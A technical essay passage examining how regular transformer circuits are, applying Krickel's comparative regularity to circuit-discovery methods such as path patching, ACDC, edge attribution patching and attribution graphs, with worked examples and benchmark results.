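The definitions can give different results for the same circuit, as this invented example shows. Researchers run a model on 1,000 prompts, and a circuit is active on 400 of them. It produces the behaviour it is supposed to explain on 120 of those 400, one rival outcome on 100, and scattered outcomes, each much rarer than the rival, on the remaining 180. Over all 1,000 prompts, the behaviour occurs 300 times. The circuit produces it 120 times, one rival route through the network produces it 90 times, and scattered routes, each rare, produce it the other 90 times.

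The circuit's success rate is 120 out of 400, or 30%, so it fails the majority test. Its share of the behaviour (the reverse share) is 120 out of 300, or 40%, so it doesn't have full reverse regularity either. But it produces the behaviour more often than it produces anything else (120 against 100), and it accounts for more of the behaviour than any other route does (120 against 90). It therefore passes both comparative tests, and Krickel's account requires only one.

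If the circuit's activity is used as a test for the behaviour, the success rate is the test's precision and the reverse share is its recall. Raising one often lowers the other. Suppose the researchers choose a stricter threshold for "active", so that only 200 prompts qualify, and the circuit produces the behaviour on 100 of them. The success rate rises to 50% and the reverse share falls to 33%, although the network hasn't changed. With an even stricter threshold, the circuit might keep only 85 of its successes, and the rival route would have more if it kept its 90.

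So with Krickel's comparisons, circuit researchers no longer need to choose an arbitrary minimum success rate, but they still need to choose an arbitrary $\tau$, which can decide the result when a comparison is close.

In the example, the behaviour also occurred on 180 of the 600 prompts where the circuit was inactive. That is 30%, the same rate as when it was active, so knowing that the circuit was active on a prompt gives no more reason to expect the behaviour. On Salmon's statistical relevance model of explanation, which Krickel discusses, only factors that change an event's probability help to explain it, so at this level of description the circuit's activity would not help to explain the behaviour.

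The circuit did bring about the behaviour 120 times, though, and the equal percentages might be misleading. Without the circuit, the behaviour might never have occurred on the 400 prompts, or other routes might have produced it just as often. The researchers could find out by ablating the circuit and rerunning the prompts. Krickel's tests don't include this comparison, but it seems worth adding for anyone who hopes to control the behaviour by disabling the circuit.

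Sampling error also matters when the margins are this small. If the prompts are a random sample from a larger task distribution, the circuit's lead of 20 over the rival outcome has a standard error of about 15, so another sample could easily reverse the order. The lead of 30 over the rival route is about twice its standard error, which is stronger but not conclusive evidence. The precision of an estimated 30% success rate hardly depends on how the other outcomes are distributed, but support for a claim that the behaviour is the most common depends on how close the runner-up is.

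### What counts as another outcome or another mechanism

Both comparisons depend on how researchers sort outcomes and routes into types. In the example, the circuit has comparative regularity because the 280 other outcomes are divided among several types. If the researchers grouped all 280 as "wrong answer", wrong answers would outnumber the 120 right ones, and the circuit would no longer have comparative regularity.

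The same difficulty affects Krickel's own example. She thinks the neurotransmitter mechanism probably has comparative regularity because its failures share no type of effect. But they all end with no neurotransmitter in the gap, and it isn't obvious why "no release" shouldn't count as a type of effect when "occult cancer" does.

The count also depends on how researchers group routes. If they decide that 31 of the 90 scattered cases are variants of the rival route, because they use most of the same attention heads, the rival's total rises to 121 and the circuit is no longer the most common route. Krickel doesn't claim to have a rule for such decisions, and she leaves open whether two mechanisms that differ by a single part are different types. She concludes that the answer depends partly on what researchers want to explain and which methods they have. If so, whether a mechanism explains a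 phenomenon also depends partly on those things.

This weakens her claim that the comparison is objective in principle. Once the types are fixed, the counting is objective, but researchers who see the counts first can choose types that favour their circuit. They can guard against this by writing down what counts as a separate outcome and how much two routes must differ before they run the prompts.

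Calling the 280 other outcomes failures assumes that the circuit is for producing the behaviour. Krickel's chapter *Types of Mechanisms* discusses this problem for biological functions. A mechanism with a function is supposed to do something and can fail to do it, and she argues that none of the accounts of function she examines can explain this unless it also uses her two kinds of regularity. Naming a circuit after a behaviour does not by itself establish that the circuit is supposed to produce it. If the researchers had started from the rival outcome, they might have named the circuit after that and counted the 120 cases of the original behaviour as failures.

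Comparison also seems to rule out the ordinary possibility that one phenomenon has two good explanations, which philosophers call multiple realisation. If two routes through a network each produced 45% of a behaviour, neither would produce more than the other, so neither would have comparative reverse regularity.

Krickel answers by comparing cases within a context. Insects see with compound eyes made of many small units called ommatidia. Among insects, this mechanism explains vision, even though most vision in other animals works differently. She takes the same approach to a mechanism with several effects. Cells use the same proteins to copy their DNA normally and to copy it a second time by mistake, but the mistake happens only in abnormal surroundings. The mechanism explains a different phenomenon in each context.

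For a neural network, a context can be a set of prompts $K$, and the researchers compare $P(A \to B \mid B, K)$ with the same probability for other routes. In the 1,000-prompt example, the rival route's 90 cases might all come from prompts in which "alongside" joins the names, and the circuit's 120 cases from prompts with "and". Each would then explain the behaviour in its own context, and reporting only that the circuit accounts for 40% of the behaviour would hide this much more regular pattern.

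But if researchers may draw the contexts wherever they like, they can make any route the most frequent one in some context by collecting the prompts it handled. Krickel asks for independent criteria for telling contexts apart. For a network, this should mean describing the prompts by features such as wording or language, which someone could check without looking at the activations. If the rival's 90 prompts have nothing in common except the route that handled them, they don't form a context.

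## How are circuits found, and what regularity do the methods assume?

Most methods for finding circuits take a set of prompts and return one subgraph for the whole set. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workflow. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it, and a number that measures it. They decide how finely to divide the network, for example into attention heads and MLP layers. Then they patch activations repeatedly and remove every connection that the behaviour does not depend on.

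Researchers fix the type of process they study when they choose the prompts, before any experiment begins. They sometimes also drop prompts on which the model does badly. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) studied six tasks in GPT-2 small, including naming the category a word belongs to ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"). This task is hard for the model, so they kept only the 198 prompts on which it gave the right categories at least 0.1 more probability than the wrong ones. This filtering is sensible for finding the circuit, but it hides how often the circuit fails.

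*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that discovery methods assume a single stable circuit for each model and task, and argues that recent work increasingly challenges this assumption. Researchers have a reason to expect one circuit per task. Sharkey and colleagues say that mechanistic interpretability relies on the hypothesis that networks generalise by using the same computation in many cases.

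### Path patching by hand

Wang and colleagues found the "Mary" circuit by working backwards from the logits. At each stage they looked for heads that directly affect the part of the circuit they had already found. Ordinary activation patching can't isolate direct effects, because a change to one head also changes every later head that reads from it. Path patching blocks those indirect routes. To measure the direct effect of a head $h$ on a receiver $r$, which can be the logits or an input to a later head, the researcher does the following:

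1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and save the activations from both runs. (Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones.)
2. Run the original prompt again, with $h$ set to its value from the altered prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. Save what $r$ would receive or compute in this run.
3. Run the original prompt once more with the saved value placed in $r$. Let everything after $r$ run normally, and measure how much the gap between the two names' logits changes.

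Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, lowered the gap most when the logits were the receiver. Wang and colleagues then used the name movers' queries (the vectors that determine which positions a head attends to) as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. In another round, they found the heads that detect the repeated name.

Each measurement was an average over more than 200 pairs of prompts, so a head that matters greatly on a few prompts can get the same score as one that matters slightly on all of them. If a head's average effect is too small to notice, researchers may also miss the earlier heads that supply its input, because they have no reason to look for them.

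### Removing edges automatically

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, too many to examine by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

ACDC starts with the full graph $G$ and works from the output back towards the input. At each node it tries removing each incoming edge in turn, which means replacing what the edge carries with its value from a corrupted prompt. It compares the model's predictions before and after using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over the prompts. If $H$ is the graph that remains so far, ACDC permanently removes an edge $e$ when

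$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau.$$

The researcher chooses the cut-off $\tau$, and a higher value gives a smaller circuit. One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

The order in which ACDC tests edges can affect which ones it keeps. Suppose either of two edges can carry the same signal. ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first, because the other still carries the signal, and then keeps the other because the signal now depends on it. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order of testing affected their results.

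### Estimating every edge at once

Because ACDC needs a separate run for each edge it tests, it becomes expensive for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the edges from two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the output is to each activation. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the estimated effect of corrupting it on a prompt $s$ is

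$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(s).$$

The first factor is the difference between $u$'s output on the corrupted prompt, $z'_u$, and on the clean one, $z_u$. The second is the slope of the loss $L$ with respect to $v$'s input. EAP multiplies the two to estimate the change in loss, assuming the slope stays at its starting value. The loss is usually the task metric with its sign reversed, so a positive score means that corrupting the edge makes performance worse.

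The estimate fails when the slope at the start is misleading. If the loss is flat around the clean prompt but rises sharply further on, EAP gives an important edge a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), instead averages the slope at $m$ points between the corrupted and the clean input:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right).$$

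Here $z$ and $z'$ are the vectors that represent the tokens of the two prompts. Hanna and colleagues found that $m = 5$ is enough. EAP and EAP-IG differed greatly on a task where the model must choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, which EAP-IG scored highly.

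Both formulas score an edge on one pair of prompts. To get a circuit for a task, researchers average an edge's scores over many pairs, then keep a fixed number of edges with the largest absolute scores or build the circuit with a greedy search.

### Learning a mask

A fourth approach trains a mask, which is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each edge. An edge with mask value $w_e$ carries a mixture of its clean and corrupted activations, with weight $w_e$ on the clean one. The network's own weights stay fixed, and training adjusts the mask to minimise something like

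$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G(x_i)\,\|\,G_w(x_i, x'_i)\big) + \lambda \sum_e w_e,$$

where $G_w$ is the masked network, $x_i$ a clean prompt and $x'_i$ its corrupted partner. The first term keeps the predictions close to the full model's, and the second charges a price $\lambda$ for each edge. Afterwards the researcher rounds the mask to zeros and ones.

This method evaluates many edges together, so it can account for edges that compensate for one another. But the mask is the same for every prompt. If the network used one route on half the prompts and another on the rest, the mask would either keep both routes on all prompts or remove one.

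### How averaging can remove an important edge

Averaging and a cut-off can together exclude an edge. Suppose researchers study 100 prompts and remove any edge whose corruption lowers the logit gap by less than 0.5 on average. Edge 1 has a large effect on 20 of the prompts and no effect on the other 80, while edge 2 has a modest effect on all of them.

| | 80 prompts | 20 prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
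| Gap in the full network | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Drop when edge 1 is corrupted | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Drop when edge 2 is corrupted | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gap without edge 1 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 2.7 |

The researchers keep edge 2, although corrupting it never changes which name the network ranks higher. Removing edge 1 makes the network rank the wrong name higher on 20 prompts, but they still remove it. If the rest of the circuit is perfect, the circuit's average gap is 2.7, which is 87% of the full network's 3.1. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance, so this circuit would meet their threshold.

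In general, an edge with effect $d$ on a share $p$ of the prompts and no effect elsewhere survives only if $pd \ge \tau$. Edge 1 would have survived if at least 25% of the prompts had been ones where it matters. The edges in a circuit therefore depend on the mix of prompts as well as on the network.

Averaging can also cancel effects of opposite sign. An edge that raises the gap by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero. Ranking edges by absolute score prevents this only if researchers take the absolute value before averaging, and even then edge 1's average would still be 0.4. ACDC is less prone to cancellation because the KL divergence rises when predictions move in either direction, but it dilutes rare effects just as much.

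*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which Yaniv Nikankin's team found that some edges had positive EAP-IG scores in one sample of a task's data and negative scores in another. The team recalculated the scores on many resamples of the data and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. The resulting circuits behaved more like the full model on several tasks, perhaps because discarding those edges removed components with strong but inconsistent effects.

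Selecting edges this way is reasonable for finding a faithful circuit, but bad for testing whether the network works regularly, because the rule favours edges with consistent effects. The rule also wouldn't remove edge 1, whose effect is rare but always in the same direction.

Researchers could partly remedy this with little extra work by reporting how often an edge's effect exceeds the cut-off, because path patching and EAP both produce a number for each pair of prompts before averaging. For edge 1 that would be 20% of prompts, and for edge 2 all of them.

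### What each kind of ablation tests

All these methods replace activations, and the choice of replacement changes the question.

| Ablation | Replacement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Does the behaviour need any output from this component? |
| Mean | The average over a reference set | Does it need the part of the output that varies across the set? |
| Resample | The value from another prompt | Does it change if the component carries that prompt's information instead? |

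A head might write the same signal, "a name comes next", on every prompt in the reference set. Zero ablation removes the signal and may ruin the prediction. Mean ablation replaces the signal with its average over the set, which is the same signal, so the head seems to do nothing. Resampling from the same set has the same result. Two of the three kinds of ablation therefore can't detect a component that behaves perfectly regularly across the reference set.

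Wang and colleagues used this property deliberately by taking their averages from sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template. This preserved the grammar, which they didn't want to study, and removed the information that a name had occurred twice. Averaging over the original sentences, which all repeat a name, would have preserved that information.

With resampling, the replacement prompt helps define the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that if the replacement prompt contains a random name, the experiment tests how the model chooses the right name over a random one. This differs slightly from testing how the model produces the right name.

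Zero ablation can work better than substituting activations from corrupted prompts, although many researchers avoid it because it can push a network into states that never occur naturally. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers whose circuits they knew in advance. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any cut-off when it used zeros, but performed poorly on both when it used activations from corrupted prompts.

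### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit $C$ in a model $M$. Let $F(C)$ be the average gap between the logits of the right and wrong names when everything outside $C$ is ablated.

*Faithfulness* requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. Hanna and colleagues, like Mueller and colleagues, use a ratio instead, which allows comparisons between tasks:

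$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the average value of the task metric and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 means that it does no better than no circuit at all.

*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both are damaged. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit, the difference

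$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Suppose a model contains two separate routes, either of which is enough for the right answer. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. If researchers knock out that route in both the circuit and the model, however, the circuit fails while the model carries on with the other route.

*Minimality* requires every component to make a difference in some setting. For each component $v$ in the circuit, there should be a set $K$ of other components for which

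$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In the two-route example, removing one part of a route may have no effect until $K$ takes out the other route.

The "Mary" circuit did well on faithfulness but had mixed results on completeness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a few. The difference between the circuit and the full model was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for bad cases found subsets that produced a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal gap. On minimality, every head changed the gap by at least 1% of its normal size in some setting, though several changed it by only slightly more.

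All three criteria compare averages, so errors on different prompts can cancel. If a circuit's gap is 1 too high on half the prompts and 1 too low on the other half, then $F(M) - F(C)$ is zero and the circuit seems perfectly faithful, even though the average absolute error is 1. A head that passes the minimality test with an average effect of 1% might matter slightly on every prompt or a lot on a few.

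Faithfulness also depends on which connections the test leaves intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two versions of the test on a task in which Pythia models had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. One version kept only the edges that ACDC had selected, while the other kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The second version raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points because it also kept edges outside the circuit.

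### Testing what each part is supposed to compute

A faithful circuit can be only a list of parts. Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about what those parts compute. The researcher writes a simple causal model of the task, matches one of its variables to a place in the network, and checks whether making the same change to each has the same effect on the output.

Mueller and colleagues use this method to test whether language models carry the one when they add. For 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the hypothetical "carry" variable is 1. For 30 + 47 it is 0. If the model computes 17 + 25 with a carry of 0, the answer should be 32 instead of 42. The researcher therefore runs the network on 17 + 25, replaces the features that supposedly hold the carry with their values from 30 + 47, and sees whether the network answers 32. This swap is called an interchange intervention. Over a set $D$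 of pairs, each with a base prompt $b$ and a source prompt $c$, the score is the share of swaps for which the simple model $\mathcal{H}$ and the network $\mathcal{N}$ agree:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow c}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow c}(b)\big].$$

Here $X$ is the variable, $\Pi$ the matching features, and the arrow means "set to its value on $c$".

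In Llama-3.1 8B, the carry variable reached 65% agreement at the best layer. On simple multiple-choice questions, the best match for a variable storing the chosen answer reached 100%. These figures are closer to a success rate than faithfulness is, because each swap either has the predicted result or doesn't. But 65% could mean that the network carries the one on only some sums, or that the researchers found only part of the signal. Sorting the failures by the numbers in the sum might help distinguish these explanations.

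The choice of pairs also affects the score. If both sums have a carry of 1, the hypothesis predicts no change, so a feature with no influence on the answer passes. Mueller and colleagues also exclude every example in which the model gets either prompt wrong, so their score measures regularity only when the model is right. Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods of searching for matching features may find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have.

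Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about a circuit by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true. For example, if a component conveys only one fact about a prompt, its activation from any other prompt with the same fact should work equally well. The researcher makes these replacements throughout the network and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

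One of Wang and colleagues' experiments follows similar logic. Suppose the S-inhibition heads convey only the position of the repeated name's first occurrence. Their outputs from a sentence with different names in the same positions should then leave the prediction unchanged. In fact this swap reduced the average gap from 3.55 to 2.45, so the heads must convey something about the name too. When Wang and colleagues reversed the position signal and kept the name signal, the gap fell to −0.99, and the model on average favoured the wrong name. They found that the results roughly fitted

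$$\text{gap} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{name}},$$

where each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for a random name.

The equation is much more informative than a list of heads, but it still describes averages. It would fit a name signal worth about 1 on every sentence, or one worth 5 on a fifth of the sentences and 0 on the rest.

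### Which methods lead

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark compares methods on four tasks, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. To avoid depending on one cut-off, it measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

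The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when circuits behave like the full model, including the effects of any parts that hurt performance.

EAP-IG had the best average results on both scores, and learned masks came close on CMD. Patching every edge individually gives the exact effects that EAP-IG estimates, but it was not reliably better. It did very well on the "Mary" task in GPT-2 small but badly on the same task in Qwen-2.5, with a CMD of 0.49 compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they used too few prompts, because exact patching is slow. They add that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

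The 2025 competition that Arad and colleagues describe used the same benchmark. A combination of three EAP variants with a learned mask scored especially well on CPR, and Nikankin's team did especially well on CMD. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, the team's method did worse than plain EAP, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method seems to depend on the metric.

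On the "Mary" task in GPT-2 small, the best methods now have almost the same CMD scores, 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Their CPR scores still differ, from 1.20 for EAP and 1.85 for EAP-IG to 2.43 for the winning combination. A score above 1 means that the circuits favour the right name more strongly than the full model does, because they leave out edges that work against that name. A method can therefore get the highest CPR score by finding circuits that behave less like the model.

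The benchmark's hidden test set for this task uses new names and objects, so a method can't do well just by fitting the words it was given. But both scores are calculated from average faithfulness, so a circuit that gives the wrong answer on a fifth of the prompts can still rank highly.

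## Can a path traced on one prompt count as a circuit?

A circuit averaged over many prompts can leave out a path that matters on only a few of them. An attribution graph avoids this problem because it traces the computation behind one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic.

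One graph can't show whether the same path recurs on other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues would like to find circuits whose connections hold everywhere, but they say their graphs are valid only locally.

### Building an attribution graph

Because single neurons often make poor features, researchers train a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates them using features that are mostly inactive and often easier to interpret. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the imitation $\hat y^\ell$ of the MLP output $y^\ell$ are

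$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises the gap between $\hat y^\ell$ and $y^\ell$ and the amount of feature activity. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and on average 235 are active on each token.

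To make a graph for one prompt, the researcher does the following:

1. Run the original model. Record where its attention heads attend, and record the transcoder's error, $y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$, at every layer and position.
2. Build a "local replacement model", in which features replace the MLP neurons and the recorded errors fill the gaps. Hold the attention patterns fixed, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream before each component reads it.
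3. Calculate the effect of each active feature on the later ones. Because step 2 fixed everything else, these effects are linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges.
4. Prune the graph. The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten.
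5. Group features that play similar roles, usually by hand. Then suppress or boost a group in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The method holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between words but not why the heads moved it. For example, when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, the graph traces "B" to a feature for the text after "(b)" but doesn't show how the model identified B as correct. Later extensions of the method also attribute attention to features.

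### How much of the computation a graph covers

A local replacement model always gives the same output as the original because the recorded errors make up any difference, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Without those corrections, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model reproduced the original's most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded the easiest cases by testing only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

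The error terms appear in the graph as nodes with outputs but no inputs, so a path that reaches one can't be traced back any further. In one example, the 18-layer model completed a sentence with "telephone", and the graph traced 61% of the influence on that word back to the prompt, leaving the other 39% unexplained. When Haiku refused a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and nobody could trace the refusal to its source. This matters for one-off processes because strange prompts seem most likely to produce them, and the transcoder also tends to do worst on those prompts.

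Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published cases as "existence proofs" and call them a biased sample, so the cases can't show how often Haiku uses mechanisms this tidy. The other prompts may involve similar mechanisms that the method missed, or much messier ones.

Interventions partly support the graphs. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another and the measured effect of ablating it. But the tests are easier to pass than they look, because fixing attention nearly guarantees that direct effects will match the graph, which leaves only indirect effects as a meaningful test. The researchers also usually chose the layer where an intervention had the largest effect. When they perturbed the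 replacement model and the original in the same way, the responses were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers, so long paths are less trustworthy than short ones.

### Swapping Texas for California

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", giving it a probability of 98%. It might have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state and then its capital.

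The attribution graph shows two routes to "Austin". In one, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and capital groups together raise the probability of "Austin". In the other, the Dallas features directly activate features that promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed five of the groups in turn by setting their features to −2 times their normal activation. In four tests "Austin" stopped being the most likely answer, and in the fifth it kept 91%. They then tried replacing the intermediate step. They took the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland and activated them in the Dallas run while suppressing the Texas features. They did the same with features from four other prompts.

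| City in the other prompt | Features added to the Dallas run | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

In all five swaps, the model named the capital of the substituted place, which is much better evidence than ablation alone. Such consistent results would be very unlikely if the Texas features had affected the answer only by accident. The run on the Dallas prompt almost certainly contains a step that represents a place and determines which capital the model names.

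But every swap in the table changed the model's run on the same prompt, using features taken from five other prompts. "Five out of five" is therefore not a success rate for two-step recall, because on another prompt the shortcut might be stronger and replacing the state might make no difference. The three swaps that didn't involve American states also needed features four times as strong, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features may fit less naturally into the mechanism.

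A better test would draw, say, 40 cities at random, change each city's prompt in turn, and fix the layers and intervention strengths in advance. It would also need a control, because strong interventions can disrupt an answer regardless of which features they change. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a suitable control, which uses random features from outside the groups that researchers have labelled, with the same number at each layer as the set being tested.

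### Looking for the same path on other prompts

To claim that a traced path is a type of mechanism, researchers have to find it again on other prompts, so they have to decide what counts as the same path. The Oakland graph has the same shape as the Dallas graph, but with features for California and Sacramento in place of those for Texas and Austin. So the path recurs if we describe it as "city, state, capital", but not if we require the same features.

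Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and compared the graphs for the three prompts. Of 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active without having much influence on the answer, so the three runs would have looked more alike if compared by activations instead of graphs.

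Counting shared features can also underestimate how much two runs have in common. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The transcoder had split what looks like a single function, promoting the word "during", into several narrower features. Two graphs might therefore share no features even if the underlying mechanism is the same. Grouping features by hand helps, but researchers may see a resemblance that isn't there.

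Interventions can test for a shared mechanism even when some features differ. In the language experiment, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "antonym" features in each of the three runs with "synonym" features from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the appropriate language, and the intervention strength needed was about the same in all three runs.

Lindsey and colleagues ran a larger experiment on rhyming poems. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku activates features for "rabbit" at the line break, before it writes the next line, which ends in "rabbit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at this planning stage, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases.

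This 70% is a success rate on fresh prompts, but for only one link in the mechanism. It measures how often a planned word determines the ending after researchers insert it, not how often the model plans a word without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked features for the other planned words, or the model may not always plan. Multiplying the two figures wouldn't give the success rate of the whole mechanism, because researchers often add features at well above their usual strength.

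### Merging graphs from many prompts

More recent work tries to combine single-prompt results systematically. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) keeps a fact the same, varies the wording over $m$ prompts, and gives each feature a score $\Phi(p)$ on each prompt $p$ for how strongly it moves. It then combines the scores with a power mean:

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p} \Phi(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

The result is called BREADTH when $\rho = \tfrac12$, which favours features that recur across wordings, and PEAK when $\rho = 2$, which favours features that move strongly on any one wording. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four wordings, while another scores 4 on one wording and 0 on the rest. Both have an ordinary average of 1, but the first has the higher BREADTH (1 against 0.25) and the second has the higher PEAK (2 against 1). Reporting both numbers would therefore distinguish features that the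 ordinary average does not.

*Circuit-Diff* also discards any feature that moves in opposite directions on different wordings. Like the rule Nikankin's team applied to edges, this makes the remaining features look more consistent.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* matches features by grouping them according to how they respond to a set of extra prompts. It calls features a "scaffold" if they appear in the graphs of two different entities and fall into the same group in both. In the capitals example, features for "say a capital" might form part of a scaffold, while those for Texas and California would not.

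Some studies compare circuits made of model components rather than transcoder features. *Query Circuits* (2025) traced one random sentence from the "Mary" task and several paraphrases of it, then compared those circuits with one averaged over 1,000 sentences. With a budget of 500 edges, 66 edges appeared in every circuit. Another 23 appeared in every circuit except the one for the original wording, so tracing only that sentence would have missed them.

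It is hard to say whether 66 shared edges is a lot, because adding paraphrases to the comparison can only lower the number, and two analyses of the same task would differ somewhat anyway. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides reference points for a similar comparison. It studies circuits that language models use to rate text, and measures overlap as the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two circuits. On one task in Qwen2.5-7B, rewording the instruction gave an overlap of 74.9% between circuits of 200 edges. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65–70%, and random circuits by less than 5%. Rewording therefore changed the circuit no more than using different data did. Across the tasks and models, renaming the labels of the prompt's fields as well as rewording the instruction reduced the overlap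 by a further 10 to 25 percentage points.

These circuits are averages over many prompts, so they probably overlap more than single-prompt graphs would. The same comparison would still be useful for attribution graphs, with the overlap between graphs for unrelated prompts as the lower reference point.

### Connections in the weights

Part of each edge in an attribution graph doesn't depend on the prompt. If feature $s$ writes to the residual stream and a later feature $t$ at the same position reads from it, the strength of that connection is

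$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\mathrm{dec},\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{\mathrm{enc},\,t} \Big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product of two vectors. Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight. It is the same on every run, so any such connection in one graph exists on every other prompt too. Connections that pass through attention heads are different, because their strength also depends on where the heads attend.

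Virtual weights have been most informative for addition. In Haiku's graph for "36+59=", one path estimates the size of the sum and another finds its last digit. On the second path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that pair, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues then ran all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and examined the virtual weights between features active on at least ten of the problems. Most of the connections made sense and followed the same general pattern as the graph for "36+59=".

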